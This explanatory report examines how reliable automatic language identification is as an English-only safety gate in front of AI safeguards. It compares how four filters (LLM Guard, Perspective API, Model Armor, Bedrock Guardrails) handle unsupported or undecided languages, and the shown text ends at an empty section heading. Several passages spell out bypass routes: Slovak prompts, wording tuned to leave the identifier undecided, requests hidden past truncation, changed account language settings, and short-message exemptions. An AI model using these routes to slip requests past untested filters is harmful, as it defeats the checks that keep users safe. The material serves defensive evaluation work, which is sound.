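# Automatic language identification as a safety gate for AI inputs: how reliable it is and what its errors mean

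## Language identifiers and their use as a gate

Language identification is the task of working out which natural language a text is in, and a program that does this is a language identifier. Translation services and builders of web text collections have long used these programs. A developer who has tested an AI system's safeguards only in certain languages can also use an identifier as a language gate, a rule that admits only text that appears to be in those languages. How much safety the gate adds depends on how often the identifier is wrong and which texts it gets wrong.

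A company might run a customer-service assistant whose safeguards, a content filter and the model's trained refusals, have been tested only in English. The claim that the assistant is safe then rests on two premises, that the safeguards stop harmful requests in English and that the requests reaching them are in English. Without a gate, the company has to assume the second premise, and a single user typing in Polish makes it false. A gate replaces that assumption with a claim the company can test, that a program admits English and turns other languages away. The company has to test the gate separately because good results for the filter in English don't show how often the gate lets Polish through.

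The company is building a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The method is older than its use in AI, and *Safety Cases* (2024) counts six British industries that present safety evidence this way. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The assistant's declared scope covers the languages, scripts and forms of writing in which the company tested the safeguards and claims safety. The gate is meant to keep inputs inside that scope.

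AI companies have begun to adopt the vocabulary of safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections from training to public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

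The same report describes a design with several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can still prevent or limit the harm. A language gate fits poorly into this design because when a Polish request gets past the English-only gate, the next layer is a content filter that nobody has tested in Polish. The filter may well work, but the company has no evidence that it does.

### From letters to scores

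*Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical identifier in four steps. The designer chooses a way to represent text, builds a model of each language from labelled training documents, and defines a function that scores how well a new document matches each language. The program then returns the language with the highest score.

Most identifiers represent text as character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. For example, "the cat" contains five 3-grams: "the", "he_", "e_c", "_ca" and "cat", where "_" marks a space. English text is full of "the" and French text is full of "que", and the counts of many such fragments together give a fairly distinctive profile. Jauhiainen and colleagues explain that whole words would be an awkward starting point, because some languages do not put spaces between words, and choosing the right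 way to split a text into words requires knowing its language, which the program has yet to identify.

Languages are much easier to tell apart when they use different scripts. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, point out that single characters can then be enough to separate them. Hindi in Devanagari and Urdu in Perso-Arabic letters, for example, share almost no characters. Longer texts are also easier to identify, because they repeat distinctive n-grams many times, while a sentence fragment may contain only a few.

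The most common way to turn n-grams into scores is fastText, a text classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) presented in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*.

1. The program looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for every feature of the text. In language identification the features are words and character n-grams.
2. It averages these vectors into one vector that represents the whole text.
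3. A linear layer converts that vector into one raw score per language. Each language has its own set of weights. The program multiplies each number in the text vector by the matching weight and adds up the products.
4. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

During training, the algorithm adjusts the vectors and weights to make the correct label's softmax score as high as possible on the labelled examples. This procedure does not involve understanding the text. The algorithm is very fast, which matters for a gate that has to check every message. Joulin and colleagues classified half a million sentences among 312,000 categories in under a minute on ordinary processors. A large language model could do the job instead, but in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) do not yet consider such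 models a practical or cost-effective substitute for general-purpose identification.

### A fixed list of answers

The label set is the list of languages an identifier can return, and the developer fixes it at training time. These lists differ widely in length. fastText's *Language identification* page offers models for 176 languages, trained on Wikipedia, Tatoeba's example sentences and SETimes, a collection of news from south-eastern Europe. The model card *fastText lid218e* describes a later model from Meta that covers 218. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems that use the fastText method: OpenLID, whose third version covers 194 languages, and GlotLID, which covers about 2,000. People speak more than 7,000 languages, so all of these lists omit most of them.

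Softmax spreads its total of one over the languages on the list and over nothing else. If s(L) is the raw score of language L, then its softmax score is

p(L) = exp(s(L)) / sum of exp(s(K)) over every language K in the label set.

A hypothetical identifier with three labels, English, French and Spanish, gives an English sentence raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the softmax score for English is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.936. The developer sets a threshold, and if no language scores above it, the input is undecided. With a threshold of 0.5, the English score is well above the minimum, so the identifier answers English.

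The same identifier has no label for Dutch. When it receives a Dutch sentence, few of the n-grams match any of its three languages well, so the raw scores are low: −1 for English, −2 for French and −3 for Spanish. Softmax still converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. English gets 0.665 because Dutch resembles it somewhat more than the other two, and the gate admits the sentence. The table adds two more sentences in languages without a label, again with invented scores.

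| Sentence | Raw scores (English, French, Spanish) | Softmax scores | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | English |
| Dutch | −1, −2, −3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | English |
| Finnish | −2, −2.3, −2.8 | 0.457, 0.338, 0.205 | undecided |
| Norwegian | −6, −9, −10 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | English |

The threshold catches the Finnish sentence because that sentence's raw scores are close together. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would also catch the Dutch sentence, but it would leave more short or unusual English sentences undecided. No threshold can separate the Norwegian sentence from the English one, because their raw scores differ by exactly ten points in every column and softmax depends only on the gaps between a sentence's scores. A text that matches every language badly can therefore get the same result as a text that matches English well.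 A score of 0.936 shows that English is far ahead of the other labels, but it can be read as a 93.6 percent probability that the text is English only if one of the labels is sure to be right.

Other language identifiers share this limitation with fastText. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) defines closed-set identification as assigning a text one language from a given set, and shows that both main families of method fit this definition. Discriminative methods such as fastText learn to separate the languages. Generative methods estimate how probable the text would be in each language, then divide each estimate by the total across the set. Either way, a language outside the set gets no probability. How common each language is in the training data can also skew the result, which matters mostly for rare languages. The fastText models for 176 languages save time by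 computing softmax along a tree of labels, multiplying the probabilities on the path to each label, but the final scores still sum to one across the set.

Fedorova and colleagues ran into the problem on a large scale while working on HPLT, a collection of web text sorted by language. The second version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, although Serbs commonly write in both. A manual inspection found that half of the supposedly Bosnian text in the collection was Serbian in Latin script. The team had discarded every answer with a softmax score below 0.5, but some labels still filled up with computer code, garbled characters and text in unlisted languages. They call these labels "trash bins", and one of them was the label for Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy. Their new version adds a label for text that is not a language,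 which covers code and garbled characters but does not directly help with real languages missing from the list.

The number of labels therefore matters for an English-only gate, even though the gate acts on only one of them. If the invented identifier had included a label for Dutch, the Dutch sentence would probably have scored highest on that label, and the gate would have rejected it. But adding labels for close relatives of English, such as Scots or Nigerian Pidgin, also gives the identifier more ways to mislabel genuine English.

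### What a gate can get right and wrong

Each input is either inside or outside the declared scope, and the gate admits or rejects it based on the identifier's output. Undecided inputs have a separate column because the identifier's output does not determine what happens to them.

| | Gate admits | Gate turns away | Identifier undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input inside the declared scope** | correct admission | false rejection | false rejection if the developer's rule is to turn undecided inputs away |
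| **Input outside the declared scope** | leak | correct rejection | leak if the developer's rule is to admit undecided inputs |

The leak rate is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the gate admits, and a developer can calculate it for one language or for all languages combined. The false rejection rate is the share of in-scope inputs that the gate rejects. The leak rate matters most for safety, but a company will be tempted to loosen a gate that rejects many legitimate users.

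Many identifier errors have no effect on the gate. If the identifier labels a Danish message as Norwegian, an English-only gate still rejects it. The gate can also admit a message it should have kept out even when the identifier is right. Suppose the company tested its safeguards only on English in standard spelling. The identifier correctly labels a message in heavily abbreviated slang as English, so the gate admits it, but the tests did not cover that form of writing. An identifier's published accuracy is therefore not a direct measure of a particular gate's leak rate.

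### The measures

Research papers on language identification report a handful of standard measures, most of which apply to one label at a time. Suppose a developer tests an English-only gate on 1,000 texts, with 200 in English and 100 in each of eight other languages. The identifier labels 190 of the English texts as English. It gives six of the other ten a different label and leaves four undecided, and the gate rejects all ten. The identifier also labels 40 of the 800 non-English texts as English. The measures for the label "English" are as follows.

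| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | of the texts labelled English, the share that are English | 190 / 230 = 82.6% |
| Recall | of the English texts, the share labelled English | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 88.4%, or 0.884 |
| False positive rate | of the texts in all other languages, the share labelled English | 40 / 800 = 5% |

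The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. An identifier therefore needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1 score.

For a gate that admits only English and rejects undecided inputs, two of these measures give the error rates directly. The false positive rate for the label "English" is the leak rate across all the other test languages combined, here 5 percent. The false rejection rate is one minus recall, here also 5 percent. Precision and F1 do not give the gate's error rates, because both depend on the mix of languages in the test. Suppose the same gate handles 10,000 messages, of which 9,900 are English. With unchanged error rates, it admits 9,405 English messages and five others. Precision is now above 99.9 percent, although the gate still admits 5 percent of the non-English messages.

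The mix of languages can also have the opposite effect, making precision much lower in use than on a balanced test. In an example that Dent and colleagues take from Caswell and colleagues (2020), an identifier reaches 99 percent precision and recall for a rare language on a balanced test. On the web, that language has 10,000 documents among 100 billion. The identifier finds 9,900 of them, but a false positive rate of only 0.01 percent adds ten million documents in other languages, and precision falls to about 0.1 percent. Fedorova and colleagues describe the same effect in a real collection. A system by Caswell's team had a median F1 score of 98 percent on benchmark data, but when people checked the text it had collected from the web, median precision was 5 percent. For this reason, Fedorova and colleagues report recall and the false positive rate alongside precision and F1.

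Researchers often summarize results for many languages with a macro-average, which is the plain average of the scores for each language. Every language counts equally, however many texts it has. Three languages with F1 scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 have a macro-average of 0.79, which is low enough that the weak score is easy to notice. When there are many languages, one weak score barely changes the average. If 199 languages score 0.98 and one scores zero, the macro-average is still 0.975. Fedorova and colleagues warn of this problem in benchmarks that average closely related languages with languages that are easy to tell apart.

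A pooled leak rate can mislead in a similar way. The 40 leaks in the example give a pooled rate of 5 percent whether five come from each of the eight languages or all 40 come from one. In the second case, the gate admits 40 percent of the texts in that language and none in the other seven. A user who wants to get around the English safeguards needs only that one language, so a safety case has to include the leak rate for each language.

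### A "solved problem"

In 2005 McNamee called language identification "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". Dent and colleagues, who quote the phrase, add that he was writing about long documents in European languages. The description was fair for such documents. In a 1994 experiment cited by Jauhiainen and colleagues, Cavnar and Trenkle used simple n-gram profiles to identify the language of 3,478 newsgroup documents in eight languages with 99.8 percent accuracy. Jauhiainen and colleagues also list the simplifications behind results of this kind: each document is in a single language, the type and amount of text are favourable, and the number of languages is small.

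Work from 2026 accepts that verdict for such material but not in general. Meister and colleagues grant that performance is often near perfect on languages with plenty of digital text, but conclude from results on rare languages, close relatives and dialects that identification "remains far from solved". They add that small spelling changes, such as omitting accents in French or Vietnamese, alter the n-gram counts enough to reduce accuracy markedly. The scores also become less reliable indicators of how often the answer is right, which weakens any threshold based on them. Dent and colleagues associate the strong results with well-written documents, each in a single widely spoken language. They note that a very short text often does not contain enough information to determine a single correct label, and that a better classifier would not change this.

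In *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, Van Der Goot (2025) compared five popular models while varying the length of the texts, the amount of training data, the kind of text, and the number of languages, scripts and language families. The number of languages had only a small effect, and a model he trained on 2,034 languages reached 94.41 percent accuracy. The hardest condition was a change of domain, where the text is of a different kind from the training data. He considers this arguably the most relevant condition too. It is the normal condition for a gate, because an identifier trained on encyclopedia articles, example sentences and news has to classify whatever users type or paste into an assistant, including half-finished sentences, misspellings, lists of names and lines of code.

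## Four AI filters and what they do with unsupported or unclear languages

A developer who puts a language identifier in front of an AI system must decide how to handle messages in unsupported languages and messages whose language the identifier cannot determine. Four existing filters take different approaches. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, checks the language of each prompt against a list of allowed languages. Google's Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity, returns an error if it cannot identify a comment's language or does not support it. Model Armor, also from Google, can detect a prompt's language but has no documented rule for rejecting a prompt because of its language. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails comes with a list of supported languages and a warning about the rest.

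Slovak is a useful test case for all four filters. LLM Guard's identifier has no label for it, Perspective does not support it, Google did not list Slovak among the languages it tested with Model Armor, and Amazon supports it in only one of the two versions of its product.

### An allowed list

LLM Guard is a Python library from the security company Protect AI that sits between an application and its language model. According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, it has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses, and developers pick the ones they need. One of the prompt scanners is a language gate. Protect AI's *Language Scanner* presents it as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, because some attackers switch languages to confuse the model. The usage example in *Language Scanner* allows only English, which makes it the same kind of gate as the customer-service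 assistant's.

The scanner works in four steps.

1. The application passes the user's prompt to the scanner.
2. An identifier scores the prompt for every language in its label set.
3. The scanner checks whether the language it has found is on the developer's allowed list.
4. It returns the prompt, a verdict (valid or not valid) and a risk score, and the application acts on the verdict.

If no language scores above the threshold, the prompt passes with the verdict "valid" and a risk score of 0. Protect AI's *Changelog* defined 0 as no risk when the company introduced risk scores in August 2023. The three returned values don't include a language or show that no language passed the threshold, so a developer who wants to know how often this happens has to log the identifier's scores separately.

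Protect AI's description of the language scanner mentions a threshold but doesn't give its default value. Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* gives a default of 0.5 for a related scanner that looks for abusive language, but the language scanner's default may differ. The threshold determines which prompts count as undecided, so a developer who relies on the gate in a safety case has to look up the value in the code of the installed version.

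The developer also chooses between two matching modes. In full-text mode the scanner treats the prompt as one text, and in sentence mode it checks each sentence separately. Protect AI added sentence mode to improve accuracy, though it is slower. In full-text mode, one Slovak sentence inside a long English message may barely affect the scores. Sentence mode scores that sentence separately, but the identifier then has less text to work with, which makes an undecided result more likely. The scanner passes undecided text, so sentence mode loses some of its benefit.

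### The identifier behind the scanner

Protect AI released the scanner on October 14, 2023, with langdetect as its language identifier. It switched to lingua on November 9 and replaced lingua six days later, so a leak rate measured in October would have been out of date by mid-November. In April 2024, Protect AI began tying its scanners to fixed revisions of their models, which makes such measurements easier to reuse.

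The identifier that replaced lingua is a public model by the developer papluca. Its model card, Hugging Face's *xlm-roberta-base-language-detection*, describes XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on text in many languages, with a linear layer on top that produces one score per language. The developer then trained it to identify languages using 70,000 labelled texts. The design is more elaborate than fastText's, but the card's sample code ends with the same softmax step. Protect AI says it supports 22 languages but lists 20, and the model card also lists 20. Neither list includes Slovak or Czech, so the closest listed relative of Slovak is Polish.

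The model reached 99.6 percent accuracy on 10,000 test texts, 500 in each language, which amounts to about 40 mistakes. It labelled all 500 English texts as English and gave that label to none of the other 9,500, so an English-only gate that used only the top label would have made no mistakes on this test. The model mislabelled 18 of the Bulgarian texts, for example, but as other non-English languages, so the gate would still have rejected them.

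An older identifier called langid, restricted to the same 20 languages, was less accurate overall at 98.5 percent, or about 150 mistakes, but its English results were also perfect. The newer model's higher accuracy is therefore no evidence that it makes a better English-only gate. The test also contains no texts in languages without a label, such as Slovak, so it provides evidence only about English and the 19 other labelled languages. The test and training texts come from the same dataset, so the result does not measure the change of domain that Van Der Goot found hardest for identifiers.

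The sample code on Hugging Face cuts off any text beyond the model's maximum length. If a gate does the same, a user can put the Slovak request after several pages of English, and the identifier will never receive it.

### A Slovak prompt at an English-only gate

Suppose a customer asks the assistant "Ako si zmením heslo?", which is Slovak for "How do I change my password?" The identifier's scores for its 20 labels must add up to one, even though none of the labels is Slovak. The table shows three possible results, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.5.

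| Polish | English | The other 18 labels together | Scanner's result | Effect at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Polish, which is not on the allowed list | correct rejection |
| 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.37 | no language above the threshold | leak |
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.14 | English | leak |

With the scores in the top row, the gate misidentifies the language but is still right not to admit the prompt, only because the label set happens to include a non-English language that resembles Slovak. In the middle row, the gate admits the prompt even though English scores 0.22, well behind Polish. The bottom row is an outright mistake, which is more plausible for a message such as "Reset hesla Windows" ("Windows password reset"), where two of the three words also occur in English.

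Raising the threshold makes this gate looser, because the scanner rejects a prompt only when a language that isn't on the allowed list scores above the threshold. At 0.9, the Polish score of 0.88 is below the threshold, so the prompt in the top row becomes undecided and the scanner passes it.

According to a comment in Protect AI's example, developers can add other language codes to the allowed list as needed. If a company added the code for Slovak to serve Slovak customers, the change would have no effect, because this identifier can never return that label. The gate would still reject some of those customers' messages as Polish and admit others as undecided.

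Nobody is likely to correct these points in LLM Guard itself, because Protect AI no longer maintains the project. The last release dates from May 2025. Its repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for a company that sells a competing product. The package still installs, and pepy.tech's *llm-guard* counted about 270,000 downloads in a 30-day period shortly before the repository closed.

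### An error in place of a score

Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, estimates how likely a comment is to make people leave a conversation. Publishers use the scores to sort comments for their moderators. Perspective filters comments rather than AI prompts, but its models also work only in certain languages. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 of them, including Czech and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) but not Slovak.

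Google (2020) gives the rules for other languages in notes within its published client code. An application can specify a comment's language when it submits the comment. Otherwise, the service tries to detect the language. It returns an error if detection fails or if it does not support the language. Slovak is unsupported, so a Slovak comment that is correctly identified gets an error and no score, but if the detector mistakes it for Czech, the Czech model scores it and the service returns no error.

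One public error log contains both kinds of failure. Some entries are rejections of the language code "la" (Latin), and others are rejections of "und" (undetermined). Each entry also lists a score, such as toxicity or threat, that was not available for that language. The log does not include the comments that caused the errors, so readers cannot tell whether any were written in Latin.

The application receives an error instead of a score, but the error does not block the comment. The website's programmer has to decide whether to hold the comment for a moderator, publish it unscored or reject it. A carelessly written program might treat a missing score as a low one and publish every comment in an unsupported language. Even so, the error is a signal that the programmer can handle and count, whereas LLM Guard's "valid" result provides no such signal.

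Perspective is still running, but its last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). The closure also affects researchers who use Perspective's scores as measurements. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for evaluating language models.

### When the application names the language

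An application can avoid detection errors by specifying the language itself. It may have a record of the language a customer chose for the account, or of which version of a website the customer is using. For a message such as "ok 2 pm", that information is more useful than anything an identifier can detect in the text. But it describes the customer, and the text may be in another language.

In Perspective, the application's choice of language takes priority over the language the service detects. If the application labels a Slovak comment as English, Perspective scores it with the English model. The response has separate fields for the detected languages and the language used, so it can at least show a mismatch.

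Model Armor relies even more on the application. It screens AI prompts and responses for hate speech, dangerous content, jailbreaks and other risks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says that developers must enable language detection, either for single requests or in a reusable template, and that Model Armor then detects the language automatically if the application leaves the optional source language field empty. If the application fills in the field, Model Armor performs no detection and relies solely on the language code it received.

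Suppose the customer-service company turns detection on but also fills in the language field from each customer's account settings. A customer with an English account who writes in Slovak then gets a filter set to English, without any identifier having run. Someone who wants to exploit this only needs to change the account language, which is much easier than finding a sentence that an identifier will misread. Using account settings therefore weakens the protection against deliberate misuse, although it may improve the results for most honest customers.

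If the field is empty, Model Armor uses the detected language to screen the text, not to decide whether to admit it. In a June 2025 overview, Google Cloud listed nine languages in which it had tested the filters for harmful content and jailbreaks: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It said the filters could work in other languages, but the quality of the results "might vary". Even if Model Armor correctly identified a prompt as Slovak, it would therefore screen it with filters that have no published test in Slovak.

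Google's description of the two settings doesn't specify what happens to a prompt whose language the detector cannot determine, and the main overview has no filter category for unsupported languages. A developer can set Model Armor to "inspect and block", but that setting applies to violations such as hate speech or a suspected jailbreak. Even then, Model Armor returns a verdict and the calling service has to do the blocking. A company that wants to block prompts in Slovak has to add its own language check before Model Armor.

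### A warning without a gate

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for AI applications on its Bedrock platform. Its warning about unsupported languages is the bluntest of the four: "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported" (*Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*). AWS strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use.

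Which languages are supported depends on the tier, the version of the safeguards that the customer selects. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, the Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish, while the Standard tier's list for content filters has 84 entries, a few of which are second scripts for the same language. AWS has tuned and tested the filters for 17 of these entries, including English and Polish. The rest, including Slovak, also count as supported, but AWS has only tested the filters for them, not tuned them. The list gives no error rates, so customers cannot tell from it how much worse the filters perform in languages they were not tuned for.

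The supported languages also differ between safeguards. In the Standard tier, Slovak is among the tested languages for content filters, jailbreak detection and denied topics (subjects the customer has ruled out). It is not on the lists for word filters, which cover only English, French and Spanish, or for sensitive personal information filters, which cover 17 languages. Script can matter too, as AWS lists Hindi in Latin letters for denied topics but not for content filters. A safety case therefore needs a separate language scope for each safeguard, because a single scope for the whole product would be misleading.

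Neither AWS page describes language detection or an option to block unsupported languages. If a customer selects the Classic tier and a user writes in Slovak, neither page mentions an error or warning. The customer has to know beforehand that the filters do not work in that language. AWS suggests the Standard tier for applications that handle multiple languages, but many companies learn that their application needs to do so only when users start writing in other languages.

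The four designs compare as follows.

| Filter | What it detects | Undecided input | Unsupported input | Who must notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | the language of every prompt, from 20 labels | passes as valid with a risk score of 0 | fails if a language off the allowed list scores above the threshold | the developer, by logging scores separately |
| Perspective API | the language of a comment, unless the application names it | returns an error | returns an error | the application, which has to handle the error |
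| Model Armor | the language of a text, if the option is on and the application names none | no documented rule | filters run, but quality may vary | the developer, before deployment |
| Bedrock Guardrails | no documented language detection | not applicable | safeguards are ineffective | the customer, before deployment |

An English-only gate for a safety case needs a rule that excludes other languages and a signal for text whose language it cannot identify. LLM Guard is the only one of the four filters with such a rule, and only Perspective has a documented signal. A developer who uses Model Armor or Bedrock Guardrails would have to add a separate language identifier and decide how to handle text whose language is unclear, which Protect AI and Google do in opposite ways.

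### Passing or refusing undecided input

One argument for passing undecided input is that most of it is probably English on an English-language service, since most users there write in English. Undecided messages include order numbers, names, one-word replies and sentences full of typing errors. Refusing them all would annoy many customers to stop a few messages in other languages.

Some developers exempt short texts because language detection can be unreliable for them. LangWatch, which makes tools for evaluating AI applications, offers a check on whether a response is in the same language as the user's input. By default, the check skips texts of fewer than seven words. That is sensible for a quality check, where skipping a message does little harm. In a security gate, the same exemption would be easy to exploit, since many harmful requests fit into six words and a user can spread a longer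 one over several messages. A program that counted words by their spaces could also exempt whole sentences in Chinese or Thai.

A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule. A developer runs 1,000 Slovak and 1,000 English prompts through a language identifier and sorts them by the highest score each one receives.

| Highest-scoring label | Slovak prompts | English prompts |
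|---|---|---|
| English, above 0.9 | 10 | 900 |
| English, between 0.5 and 0.9 | 40 | 60 |
| another language, above 0.9 | 500 | 2 |
| another language, between 0.5 and 0.9 | 300 | 8 |
| no language above 0.5 | 150 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the identifier labels 50 Slovak prompts as English and leaves 150 undecided. A gate that rejects undecided input lets through only the 50 mislabeled prompts, while a gate that accepts it lets through all 200. The same calculation for the English prompts and for a threshold of 0.9 gives these rates.

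| Threshold | Rule for undecided input | Leak rate for Slovak | False rejection rate for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pass | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | refuse | 5% | 4% |
| 0.9 | pass | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | refuse | 1% | 10% |

Every row uses the same identifier. With a threshold of 0.9, changing the rule for undecided input raises the Slovak leak rate from 1 percent to 50 percent. This difference would not appear if the leak rate counted only prompts labelled as English.

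The argument about users also holds in this example. If 9,900 of 10,000 messages are English and the other 100 are Slovak, a threshold of 0.5 leaves 297 English and 15 Slovak messages undecided. Refusing them blocks about 20 English messages for every Slovak one, which is a bad trade-off for a company that mainly wants to avoid confusing answers in the wrong language.

The share of undecided messages that are in English matters less for a safety claim. Someone trying to get past the English safeguards can reword a request until the identifier is unsure, then reuse that wording. How often this will work can't be estimated from the average customer's messages. The customer-service company could more easily defend letting undecided input through if it had tested its safeguards in many languages.

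An identifier can leave the decision about unclear input to the program that called it. Pharia Inference SDK's *Source code for pharia_inference_sdk.core.detect_language* contains a function that does this by returning no language when none scores above the threshold. The calling program can then use a narrower exemption than LLM Guard's. It might refuse all undecided input except order numbers and a fixed list of harmless replies such as "ok" and "thanks". It could also admit undecided prompts in which English has the highest score, although this would bring back some leaks from languages that resemble English. The developer would have to measure the leak rate again with each exemption in place, counting every undecided prompt that the gate admits.

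## Tweets: short messages and dialects of English

A gate in front of a chat assistant has to judge many short replies such as "ok", which give a language identifier very little evidence. *Are you speaking my languages?* (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on speech transcription, gives the example of "ja", which exists in more than ten languages. It means "yes" in German, "I" in Polish and "and" in Finnish, so a message that consists only of "ja" has no single right label.

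Longer messages are easier to identify because each word or n-gram adds evidence. Suppose an identifier must choose between English and Dutch, starts from even odds, and receives words that are on average twice as common in English as in Dutch. Each word then doubles the odds of English, on average.

| Words in the message | Odds of English to Dutch | Probability of English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
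| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% |
| 7 | 128 to 1 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The factor of two is invented, and real words vary widely in how much they change the odds. "The" is far more common in English than in Dutch, but "water" and "in" are words in both languages and hardly change the odds. Most names and numbers don't change them either, so the language of a list of ten names can be as hard to identify as that of a single word.

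The calculation also treats every word as independent evidence. Some identifiers make the same assumption about n-grams, even though n-grams overlap, and this can produce wrong answers with very high confidence. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) reports that langid.py, a popular open-source identifier, classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9 percent confidence. At that level of confidence, lowering the gate's threshold would not have helped the writer. The writer used "af" for emphasis and "den" for "then", but both are also common Danish words, which probably explains the error.

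### The TweetLID competition

*TweetLID*, by Zubiaga, San Vicente and colleagues, describes a competition of the same name that tested language identifiers on tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician, Basque and English. The organizers collected tweets posted in March 2014 in Portugal and three bilingual regions of Spain. Annotators who knew the local languages labelled almost 35,000 of them. Seven teams had a month to build their systems with about 15,000 of the labelled tweets, then 72 hours to label the rest.

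The annotators marked some tweets as ambiguous between languages. One was "Acabo de publicar una foto" ("I just published a photo"), which is correct in both Spanish and Catalan, and the organizers accepted either answer. A Spanish-only gate would admit the tweet if it were labeled Spanish and reject it if it were labeled Catalan. Admitting it is easy to defend, because the text is valid Spanish.

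Laughter such as "jajaja" and international words such as "ok" received the label "undeterminable". For scoring, the organizers merged this label with the one for other languages, such as Dutch, because both kinds of tweet fell outside the task. An English-only assistant should normally accept "ok" and reject Dutch, so a system could score well on the merged category and still be of little use as a gate.

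The best macro-averaged F1 score was 0.752 when teams could train only on the supplied tweets and 0.753 when they could also use outside data. Most teams did worse when they added outside text such as news or Wikipedia articles. Twitter's own identifier scored 0.463, partly because it had no labels for Basque, Catalan or Galician. These results are more than a decade old, but *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) still uses the tweets to test newer identifiers.

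A second group of annotators relabelled a tenth of the competition's tweets and agreed with the first on 96.1 percent of those with 41 to 60 characters, 91.9 percent of those with 21 to 40, and 81.9 percent of those with 20 or fewer. The systems' scores began to fall on tweets shorter than 60 characters and dropped sharply at 20 or fewer. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that identifiers could still improve on tweets of 20 to 60 characters, where people do well, but perhaps not on the shortest ones.

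### Ten characters and a hundred

Van Der Goot tested the effect of length more systematically in his 2025 comparison of five models. He cut texts to at most 10, 100 or 1,000 characters, roughly a word, a sentence and a paragraph. He combined each length with 10, 100 or 1,000 training texts per language and with 10, 100 or 1,000 languages. He trained each model on three random samples for each combination, for a total of 81 runs per model. In most combinations, 100 characters worked about as well as 1,000. At 10 characters, even the most robust model, the large pretrained model Glot500, broke down.

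He concludes that 1,000 training texts per language, each at most 100 characters long, are enough for robust identification. This helps someone building an identifier, who can train it faster and include languages with little text. It does not mean that the finished program works on any message of up to 100 characters. A hundred characters of English is about 17 words, and many chat messages are much shorter, so the relevant result for them is the breakdown at 10 characters.

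Tweets also differ in style from most training text. Van Der Goot trained fastText on a mix of encyclopedia articles, news and religious texts. It identified the language of new texts of these kinds with 96 to 98 percent accuracy, but its accuracy on social media was 72.4 percent. Naive Bayes, a simpler model, reached 85.7 percent on social media.

His largest model, with 2,034 languages, recognized 87.8 percent of the English test texts. An English-only gate built on it would have turned away about one English text in eight, although some of the test labels may have been wrong. He inspected the texts that the model had wrongly labelled English and found mainly short sentences, quotations and sentences containing names.

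*Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (July 2026) presents a simple classifier for six languages. In a small experiment, it recognized 82.5 percent of English texts under 50 characters, 95.5 percent of those between 50 and 150, and all of those above 150. Turkish, which has more distinctive letters, scored 100 percent at every length. A stronger classifier would probably make fewer mistakes on the short English texts, but these results show how much a single accuracy figure depends on the lengths of the texts tested.

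Current benchmarks contain few texts as short as a chat reply. In *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark of web text, the average line has 219 characters in German, 264 in Dutch and 172 in Portuguese. A developer who relies on such a benchmark should also test the identifier on real chat messages and report error rates by message length.

Laurie Burchell of the University of Edinburgh recommends "extreme suspicion" towards texts with fewer than about five to seven tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. This rule of thumb comes from *Language identification for dataset building*, the slides for a talk on collecting training text. Someone collecting web text can discard such fragments and lose little. A gate cannot discard a customer's reply, and exempting short messages would open the same loophole as LangWatch's seven-word minimum.

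### English labelled as another language

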